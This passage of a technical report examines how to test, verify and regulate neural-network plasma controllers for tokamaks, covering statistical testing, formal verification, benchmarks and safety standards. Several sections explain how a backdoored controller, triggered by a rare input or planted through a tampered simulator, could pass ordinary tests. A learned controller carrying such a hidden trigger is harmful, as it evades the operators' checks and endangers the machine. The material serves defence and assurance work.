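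The length of the discharges matters too. If each lasts 3 seconds, 3,000 of them add up to 2.5 hours of plasma. If a failure is equally likely at any moment, this clean record would still allow a 15% chance of failure in a single 500-second pulse on ITER.

Real discharges are not fully independent either. Those on the same day often share a target, a patch panel arrangement and the condition of the wall. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

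n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of discharges per day and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 discharges a day and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 discharges provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. Retraining the network weakens the evidence further, because the old results came from a different controller.

Testing on the machine is not enough to rule out an unacceptable risk of the most severe disruptions. To show that a controller would cause fewer than one such disruption, on average, in the machine's lifetime, engineers would need three times as many discharges without one as the machine will ever run. They therefore also have to rely on protection that is independent of the controller.

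### Why clean tests are no evidence against a hidden trigger

The 3/n bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If a backdoor's trigger appears in a fraction q of test discharges, the chance that n tests include it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

An attacker would choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary operation, so a compromised controller would pass any number of tests under ordinary conditions as easily as a sound one. Tests during the flat-top likewise provide no evidence about an accidental fault that appears only during the ramp-down.

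Engineers cannot test a learned controller on every possible input. The DIII-D network that tolerates missing sensors reads up to 114 magnetic signals. Even if each signal could take only two values, there would be about 2 × 10³⁴ combinations.

A program that searches for failures can do better than random tests. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a program that designs input signals to make a neural controller for a levitating magnet violate its specification. But a search can miss failures, as Acero nearly always did with the backdoored cruise controllers.

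### Proving limits on a network's commands

A proof can cover every input in a given range, including a trigger no one has thought of. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes between verifying a network alone and verifying it together with a model of the system it controls.

A verification tool that checks the network alone calculates limits on its output. For example, a tiny network might add two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2. This limit is correct but too loose, because the two neurons are never active together and the true maximum is 1. If the tool splits the range at zero and checks each half separately, it finds the exact maximum. Larger networks can require an enormous number of splits.

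How easily engineers can check a network can depend more on its number of inputs than on its number of weights. The EXL-50U network has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 198,000 weights, but its only input is the plasma's height. Engineers can therefore plot its voltage against height and see its complete response as one curve. A backdoor in the weights could respond only to particular heights, so it would probably show up in the plot. The 2025 DIII-D network has only about 38,000 weights, but it has 132 inputs, so engineers can't plot its complete response this way.

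Current verification tools can handle networks with a similar number of neurons but fewer inputs. For example, researchers have proved several safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and are a standard benchmark. Each has 300 hidden neurons, slightly more than the DIII-D network's 256, but only five inputs. However, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call neural network verification an open problem.

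The closest example in fusion is a network that describes a plasma rather than controlling one. Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025), in *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, trained a network of about 1,000 weights to calculate magnetic flux. They used a tool called Marabou to search for cases where the network misplaced the plasma's magnetic centre. They found none for elongations between 1 and 3, which the training had covered, but found some between 4 and 4.5.

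Even for this small network, one search took almost five hours, or 45 minutes when split into eight parts. The result is also limited, because the researchers kept every other shape setting fixed and their search zones left out a narrow strip just below the expected centre.

### Proving that the plasma stays under control

To prove something about the plasma, engineers have to combine limits on the network's output with a plasma model. One example is the simple model of height control, dz/dt = γz − bu, with the earlier values of 100 per second for γ and 5 cm for the point of no recovery. To prove that the plasma never moves more than 1 cm from its target, engineers need to show that at 1 cm the network always pushes back harder than the instability pushes outwards, which takes more than 20% of full strength. The plasma then cannot cross the 1 cm line, however long the discharge lasts. A barrier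 function extends this argument to systems with many variables.

The proof becomes harder once it allows for uncertainty. If γ could be as high as 200 per second, the network has to command more than 40% of full strength. If the height measurement could also be wrong by 2 mm, the network has to do so for every reading between 8 and 12 mm. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies controllers with this kind of uncertainty. A real proof would also have to account for delays and the currents left in the coils and wall.

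A Lyapunov function can also prove that the plasma returns to its target. This is a quantity that keeps falling until the plasma gets there, such as z² in the simple model. For more complicated systems, researchers sometimes train a second network to represent the function and then verify that it always falls. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a new technique in the tool that won the 2025 competition can cut the time for such checks by more than half.

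Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and calculates every state the system could reach after each command. *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes a tool that does this for systems with neural controllers. The exact set is usually too complicated to calculate, so tools enclose it in a simpler, slightly larger one. An unstable plasma can make the extra margin grow rapidly. If the calculation doesn't capture how the network would correct an error, 1 mm of extra margin grows to 2 cm in 30 milliseconds at a growth rate of 100 per second.

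Standard test problems for these tools typically have about a dozen variables or fewer and last tens of control steps. The DIII-D network issued about 12,000 commands in its 3-second run. Nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a learned plasma controller.

| Method | What it could prove | Plasma model it would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outputs | Commands stay within a range for a given set of sensor readings | None for the network itself, but engineers need a magnetic model to know which readings go with which plasma |
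| Barrier function | The plasma never leaves a safe region | Limits on the growth rate, coil strength, delay and measurement error at the edge of that region |
| Lyapunov function | The plasma returns to its target | The same limits everywhere the plasma might return from |
| Reachability analysis | The plasma stays safe for a fixed time | Equations for the plasma, coils and wall throughout that time, with limits on their errors |

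A correct proof about a controller can still be misleading if it relies on a wrong model of the plasma. A linear quadratic regulator is mathematically guaranteed to stabilise the model it was designed for. Xing and colleagues designed theirs on a simplified two-variable model, which may help explain why it stayed off target in the simulated test described earlier. Their simulator also updates its equations every 10 milliseconds as the plasma changes, so a proof based on one set of equations would not cover a whole discharge.

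### RL4F, a benchmark built from DIII-D data

Engineers can also train the plasma model on past discharges, as Bao and colleagues did for RL4F, a public benchmark that compares methods of offline reinforcement learning. In these methods, a policy learns from existing data without trying its commands on the machine. Bao and colleagues trained 25 neural networks on DIII-D data, and the networks' average prediction takes the place of the tokamak. Each policy sets heating, beam torque and gas to make one of the plasma's profiles follow a changing target.

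The June 2026 paper covers rotation, density, temperature and pressure. Sina Tech's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reported in December that the benchmark now had six tasks and that the NeurIPS conference had accepted it. None of the 12 methods was best at everything. One, RAMBO, had the smallest rotation error, but its density error was 2.3 times that of the best method and its temperature error 3.4 times.

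Each method runs ten times on each of 300 test discharges. These 3,000 runs would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 if they were independent trials on a real tokamak. But they all use the same learned model, which is only moderately accurate. For real discharges outside its training data, it explains 89% of the variation in the main component of the pressure profile, but only 46% for density and 45% for rotation. The simulated DIII-D is much more predictable than the real one. When Bao and colleagues trained new models on data from the learned model, these explained 85% of the variation in density and 91% in rotation.

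RL4F also leaves out most of what matters for disruptions. Its data come only from the flat-top phase and exclude outliers, and its score measures only how closely a profile follows its target. A policy could score well while moving the plasma towards an instability. Bao and colleagues warn that good results on the benchmark do not replace tests on a real device. Researchers can still use it to compare training methods before using time on a tokamak. Because its code and models are public, they could also plant backdoors in copies and see which tests detect them.

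### From the control computer to the plasma

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the network runs on the real control computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can reveal a reversed sign, a wrong unit, a late command or a mistake in converting the network to real-time code. DIII-D has a similar setup using GSevolve, a simulator that connects directly to the machine's plasma control system.

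Even so, neither GSevolve nor NSFsim predicted the large X-point error that Sorokin and colleagues found on the machine. GSevolve replays the plasma's temperature and pressure profiles and does not calculate how they respond to the controller. Subbotin and colleagues took NSFsim's model of the choppers from GSevolve (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*), so a mistake in that model could go unnoticed in both simulators.

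The next step is to give the network brief control of a real plasma when a failure would do little damage. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues tested their network at the end of discharges to avoid disturbing other experiments. They gave it control for only half a second in the first test, before the 3-second run in which they switched off the fast vertical loop. Removing protection in stages is sensible, but one discharge without a failure is very little evidence for moving to the next stage, because by the same statistics it shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

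Tests should also cover the handover from the network to the next controller. In the EXL-50U discharge that Xing and colleagues describe in detail, the plasma moved far from its target after the network's control period ended, so they leave this movement out of their assessment. The network may not have caused it, but a controller can leave behind a plasma or coil currents that the next controller cannot handle.

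In later stages, the team can raise the plasma current in small steps and record its predictions before each one, as Wang and colleagues did on TCV. Recording the predictions first makes the test more demanding, because the team cannot adjust them to fit the results. The team could also agree beforehand how large a prediction error should stop the next increase.

### What engineers expect of PID control

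Most tokamaks use PID controllers without a proof that they can control every real plasma, so it would be unfair to require such a proof only for neural networks. Engineers accept PID controllers partly because they have long experience with them and partly because PID controllers are easier to check than networks.

For a PID controller and a linear plasma model, an engineer can calculate how much the growth rate or the delay could increase before control becomes unstable. The same calculation works for a network when the plasma is close to its target, where small changes in the network's inputs produce nearly proportional changes in its commands. But a PID controller has three gains, while the 2025 DIII-D network has 2,376, one for each pairing of its 132 inputs and 18 outputs. The network's gains can also change when the plasma moves further from the target.

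| | PID on EXL-50U | Network on EXL-50U | 2025 network on DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers | 3 gains | About 198,000 | About 38,000 |
| Inputs | Height error and its history | Height | 132 readings |
| Commands | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| How engineers can inspect its response | From the formula | By plotting one curve | Only in part, near chosen plasmas |
| Experience on the machine | Everyday operation | Slightly more than ten discharges | Two experimental sessions |

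A fair comparison also needs a well-tuned PID controller. In their simulations, Xing and colleagues used a PID controller with an integral term 12.5 times weaker than the one they give for the real machine, and they added a filter to its derivative term. The network's faster settling and lower voltage are therefore weak evidence that it would outperform the PID controller that EXL-50U uses.

Showing that a network causes fewer disruptions than PID control would take a long campaign on most machines. If 4% of discharges disrupt under PID control and the network halves that rate, operators would need about 1,100 discharges with each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate fell from EXL-50U's 38% to 19%, about 85 discharges with each would be enough. Tests on a machine that disrupts often, such as EXL-50U, could therefore give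 an early answer, although the result might not apply to a larger tokamak.

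## Standards and regulation for learned controllers in fusion plants

Operators largely decide how thoroughly to test a learned controller, because fusion licensing in the US and the UK concerns radiation and people's safety, not damage to the machine. Engineering standards can also cover property damage, but their methods do not suit neural networks.

### Fusion licensing in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates fusion machines through its rules for byproduct material, a legal category that includes material made radioactive in reactors and particle accelerators. The same rules cover portable gauges and industrial irradiators. In 2023 the commissioners chose these rules over those for fission plants. They also rejected a hybrid approach that would have started with the byproduct rules and later set criteria for moving some designs to the fission rules. A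 2024 law then placed all radioactive material from fusion machines in the byproduct category.

The NRC's detailed rule is still a proposal, published on 26 February as *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) and open for comment until 27 May. The NRC (2026) told Congress in March that it would finish the rule by December 2027. It is also rewriting its byproduct rules as a whole, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version of those rules. Details of the fusion proposal could therefore change before it takes effect.

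The NRC bases its approach on features that all current fusion designs share. The designs contain no fissile material, fusion stops by itself when something goes wrong, and the structures need no active cooling after shutdown to keep radioactive material confined. The NRC also expects credible accidents to give a person offsite a low dose, for example less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts). One rem is ten times the annual dose limit for a member of the public from a licensed site.

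An applicant with more than a set amount of unsealed radioactive material must either prepare an emergency plan or show that a release could not give anyone offsite a dose above 1 rem. A disruption that melted the inner wall but released no radioactive material would not affect whether the applicant needs a plan.

The proposed rule requires applications to describe the machine, the radiation safety organisation, training, inspection and maintenance, the method for tracking radioactive material, and the operating and emergency procedures that matter for radiation safety. None of these specifically concerns plasma control software. The NRC can still ask for more information or add licence conditions, so it could examine a learned controller if it saw a radiation hazard.

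Under the NRC's draft guidance, *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, an applicant "may consider" a disruption caused by loss of plasma control as a possible start of an incident, alongside electric arcs, coolant leaks and dust explosions. The guidance also warns that improper operation could damage the machine and possibly expose people to too much radiation. It is not binding, and it treats a disruption mainly as a possible cause of exposure or release.

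Nuclear Engineering International's *Building the fusion energy rulebook* makes a similar distinction. It lists high magnetic fields, cryogenic leaks and thermal shock from a disruption as hazards typical of large industrial plants, and lists confinement of radioactive material and shielding separately.

Damage that releases no radioactive material can still expose workers to radiation, because they may have to repair an activated machine. The draft guidance covers this through maintenance procedures and dose limits. Existing US rules also require a report within 24 hours if equipment needed to prevent a release or overexposure fails and no backup is available. A breached vacuum vessel could meet that condition, but a melted tile probably would not.

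Access control creates a conflict specific to tokamaks. In the draft guidance, "interlock" usually means a device that reduces radiation if someone enters a dangerous area. Such an entry should stop the machine, but stopping a tokamak abruptly at full current can cause a disruption. Protecting the person comes first, and designers should count these stops in the disruption budget.

Under the guidance, applicants also promise to revise their procedures only after management and the radiation safety officer have approved the changes in writing and staff have been trained. A new set of network weights is not a written procedure, so a company could probably retrain its controller without these steps unless its licence required them.

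### The role of the states

State governments, not the NRC, will license most fusion machines in the US. Forty "Agreement States" have taken over licensing from the NRC and oversee about 90% of the country's licensed nuclear materials, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). The NRC checks that their programmes are adequate and compatible with its own, and keeps authority over national defence and security. When a new federal rule is introduced, states normally have three years to adopt compatible rules.

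According to the NRC, Massachusetts oversees radioactive material at SPARC, and Virginia will oversee it at ARC. Massachusetts granted SPARC's materials licence in October 2024. SPARC's developer prepared the application using NRC guidance written for particle accelerators.

Licences in 2026 went to fusion machines other than tokamaks. World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026) reports the first licence under a state framework written specifically for fusion. It went to Type One Energy, which is developing a stellarator, a machine that confines plasma without relying on a large plasma current. World Nuclear News also reports Washington State's licences for Helion (*Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026) and a licence for Pacific Fusion (*Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus*, 2026). Both companies are building pulsed machines. These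 decisions therefore give little indication of how a state would treat a tokamak whose controller caused repeated disruptions.

Future federal rules could deal with controllers more directly. The NRC expects to start work in 2028 on a system for certifying a fusion design once for use at many sites. If a certified design included a particular neural network, regulators would have to decide whether each retraining required a new review. The NRC is also monitoring industry standards for fusion and may adopt some of them, which could add requirements that its own rule lacks.

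### The UK's approach

In the UK, Section 156 of the *Energy Act 2023* exempts any site that produces heat or electricity by fusion from needing a nuclear site licence, unless the site also has a nuclear reactor. *The Energy Act 2023 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2024* brought the section into force on 10 September 2024.

Ministers argued that site licensing would be disproportionate because it was designed for greater hazards. The UK Government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* correctly states that fusion needs no fissile material and cannot have a runaway reaction, but neither point concerns the cost of a damaged machine.

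*The future for fusion*, by the law firm CMS, confirms that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses fission plants, will not regulate fusion facilities. In England, the Environment Agency regulates radioactive material and waste, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety. The Environment Agency's *Regulating fusion* (2021) describes this division at Culham, where JET operated. Slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office compare this system with the regulation of medical cyclotrons and large industrial irradiators.

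The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) could take an interest in a learned controller if a disruption might injure someone, for example through a coolant leak in an occupied area. British health and safety law protects workers and the public from the risks of work, so it could apply to software as well as hardware. If a disruption would only damage an expensive wall panel in a sealed building, HSE would have much less reason to intervene.

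### ITER as a French nuclear installation

ITER is regulated more heavily. A French decree of November 2012 authorised it as a basic nuclear installation, the legal category that also includes power reactors. Its regulator is the French nuclear safety authority, known since January 2025 as ASNR.

ITER also plans to hold more tritium than the American companies expect to need. The NRC cites a maximum of about 4 kilograms for ITER and 5 to 10 million curies (roughly 0.5 to 1 kilogram) for commercial designs.

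French nuclear law requires the operator to identify the components that protect public safety, health and the environment, and to show that they will work. ITER's vacuum vessel is one of them because it confines tritium and radioactive dust, so the forces from disruptions belong in the safety case even if nobody expects them to cause a release. The regulator therefore has a reason to ask how many severe disruptions the vessel can survive, but not necessarily why the controller caused them. ITER's interlocks protect the machine itself.

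| Regime | Main concern | A disruption that damages only the machine |
|---|---|---|
| US: NRC and Agreement States | Radioactive material and radiation doses | Mostly the operator's problem, unless it threatens a release, disables required protection or exposes workers during repair |
| UK: Environment Agency and HSE | Radioactive material, waste, and safety of workers and the public | Mostly the operator's problem, unless it could injure someone or release material |
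| France: ASNR, for ITER | Public safety, health and the environment | Relevant if it loads or weakens a component that confines radioactive material |

### Functional safety: IEC 61508

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed, such as a sensor and valve that stop a tank from overflowing. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its definition of harm includes damage to property, and engineers can also use the standard for systems that protect equipment. ITER's designers modelled the integrity levels of their interlocks on IEC 61508.

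The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own failure target. For a protection system that has to act no more than once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
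| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A height controller works continuously, so the hourly column would apply if safety depended on it. Even the easiest level in that column requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. By the same statistics as for clean discharges, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours of plasma, or 34 years, without a failure.

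IEC 61508 treats software faults as systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions arise. Engineers therefore usually justify conventional software by following a strict development process rather than by running it for 34 years. They write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it, review the code and test it. The standard recommends stricter methods for higher safety integrity levels.

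This process works poorly for neural networks. In the 2025 DIII-D network, no identifiable group of weights implements "keep the X-point on target", so a reviewer cannot trace that requirement to specific code. Engineers can apply the process to the training software and the program that runs the network, but the trained network can still behave wrongly when both are correct.

The standard's 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice is narrower than a ban on neural networks, and a developer may depart from it with a good justification. The developer would still find it difficult to persuade an assessor that a network should perform the final protective function.

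### ISO/IEC work on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives engineers a way to classify the use of AI around safety functions. It contains guidance, not requirements that a product can be certified against. Its classification depends partly on what the AI does:

- At levels A1 and A2, the AI is part of a safety-related system while it runs. At A1 it can make automatic decisions about the system's function, and at A2 it cannot.
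- Levels B1 and B2 apply the same distinction to AI that engineers use while developing a safety-related system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the protection act more often.
- At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it.

If independent interlocks protect the machine, a learned coil controller would normally be at level C. Level D would be wrong because a bad command can create the emergency that the interlocks have to handle. A neural network that triggered a disruption mitigation system on its own would be at level A1. The two could require very different evidence, even if they were trained the same way.

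The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. Class III has no known set of adequate methods. The EXL-50U network, which has one input and one output, might reach Class II if engineers plotted its response and verified a limit on the plasma's movement. The case for Class II would be much weaker for the DIII-D network, which has 132 inputs. These are judgements based on the published designs, as nobody appears to have classified either controller.

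ISO and IEC have also been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements. It could eventually give assessors a more definite test, but they would still need an adequate plasma model.

### Industrial security: IEC 62443

Functional safety standards mostly cover accidental failures, while the IEC 62443 series covers attacks on industrial control systems. Engineers following the series divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and control the connections between zones, called conduits. A tokamak's interlocks should be in a different zone from its plasma control system, so that access to one does not give access to the other.

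Each zone gets a target security level. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. An operator worried about something like fast16, which took unusual expertise, would need to consider level 4 for any computer that could change the controller.

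The series works well against some of the threats described earlier. Authentication and access control make it harder to replace a weights file, and integrity checks can detect a replacement. Restricting data flows can stop an intruder on the office network from reaching the sensor electronics.

IEC 62443 offers less protection against a compromised neural network that arrives through an approved route. Part 4-1 requires suppliers to develop products securely, but it was written for conventional software. A supplier could review its code, sign its files and fix known vulnerabilities, yet still train the network on a tampered simulator. Operators can extend their security zones to cover the simulator, training data and training computers, but if these belong to a supplier, the operator will need to write that requirement into the contract.

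### What regulators and security agencies advise about AI

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend using established safety and security engineering where possible, and basing the level of scrutiny on the AI's autonomy and the consequences of a failure. The paper also covers human oversight and managing the AI throughout its life.

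By these criteria, a learned coil controller has nearly complete autonomy while it is running. The consequences of a failure depend on the machine, so the same network could need only light scrutiny on a small research tokamak but much more on a power plant. The paper creates no new legal requirements, and the British regulator that signed it does not regulate fusion.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, ask whether it is the right tool, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback.

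People react too slowly to correct a plasma controller's coil commands during a discharge, so human oversight has to work differently than it does for a slow industrial process. People can approve the network beforehand, set its limits and investigate afterwards, but only an automatic fallback can correct a command in time. A rule that merely required a person in the control room would add little protection against losing control of the plasma's height.

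### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity. A plasma controller in a European fusion power plant might belong in this category, but the Act's text can be read either way.

The argument for including it comes from the Act's definition of a safety component, which covers a component that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety *or property*. A controller that can destroy a tokamak's inner wall seems to meet the second part, even if the damage stays inside the building.

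Recital 55, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the Act, supports the argument against treating a plasma controller as one of these safety components. It describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. A tokamak cannot run without plasma control, so the controller looks more like ordinary operating equipment.

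A disruption predictor that triggers the mitigation system is a better match, because its purpose is protection and the plasma can run without it. An ordinary coil controller seems slightly more likely to be excluded than included, but the reference to property makes this uncertain. A controller that both shapes the plasma and triggers protective actions would be harder to exclude.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption should cover a network built only for experiments on a machine such as TCV, if that machine were in the EU (TCV is in Switzerland, which is not a member). A commercial power plant could not rely on the exemption just because its controller had started as a research project. A demonstration plant that sold electricity while conducting experiments would be a difficult case, because research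 would not be its sole purpose.

The Act's obligations for this category were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. No fusion power plant in the EU is due to operate before either date, so designers should plan for the obligations to be in force when their plants start operating.

If the category applied, the supplier would need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The Act also requires measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data, compromised pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements address backdoors more directly than the NRC's proposed fusion rule does. For critical infrastructure, however, suppliers generally assess their own compliance, so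 an outside laboratory would not necessarily check for a backdoor.

### Where assurance is needed

One view is that the learned controller should stay outside the safety-rated part of the plant and engineers should certify only the protection system. The designers of the TCV controllers recommended something close to this for machines that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. A protection system that uses fixed logic and a few measured limits is much easier to certify than a neural network. This arrangement also lets engineers retrain the network as walls, sensors and magnets change over time, without repeating the whole certification.

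This approach also avoids creating false confidence in the network. No current method can prove that a network with more than 100 inputs will control every real plasma, and a certificate that implied such proof could lead operators to weaken the protection. This approach is the only one that still works when the network contains an undiscovered backdoor.

The opposing view is that the network needs its own assurance because protection is neither perfect nor free. A simple estimate shows the dependence:

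unprotected disruptions per year = emergencies per year × probability that protection fails

If a plant has 10 emergencies a year and its protection fails in one of every 1,000, an unprotected disruption should occur on average once a century. If a faulty or compromised controller causes 100 emergencies a year, that becomes once a decade, even though the protection is as reliable as before. The protection's certification therefore depends on an assumption about how often the controller causes emergencies. IEC 61508 accounts for this by setting a different target for protection that must act more than once a year.

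Even a successful emergency shutdown interrupts production. At full power on ITER, firing the mitigation system could also leave a damaging beam of runaway electrons, so a controller that relied on the system to correct its mistakes could damage the machine even if the system worked every time.

The dispute is partly about who should require the evidence. A radiation regulator has good reason to focus on confinement and doses. If a disruption cannot release much radioactive material, asking the regulator to approve every retraining would cost a lot and do little for public safety. The owner has a much stronger reason to examine the controller because it pays for repairs and loses electricity sales. Lenders and insurers share some of that loss and could make evidence a condition of loans and coverage.

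Certifying the protection system should come first because the system works against causes of disruption that nobody has identified. Certification alone is not enough for a machine that disruptions can seriously damage, so the owner should also set a maximum rate at which the controller may trigger the protection system, test whether the controller stays below it, and control access to everything used in training. These steps do not prove that the network is safe, but engineers can carry them out with existing methods.

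Engineers cannot keep a learned predictor outside the safety boundary if it is the only system that can detect a disruption in time. They have to either assure the predictor or add an independent detector. The detector is the better choice where a simple measured limit would give enough warning.
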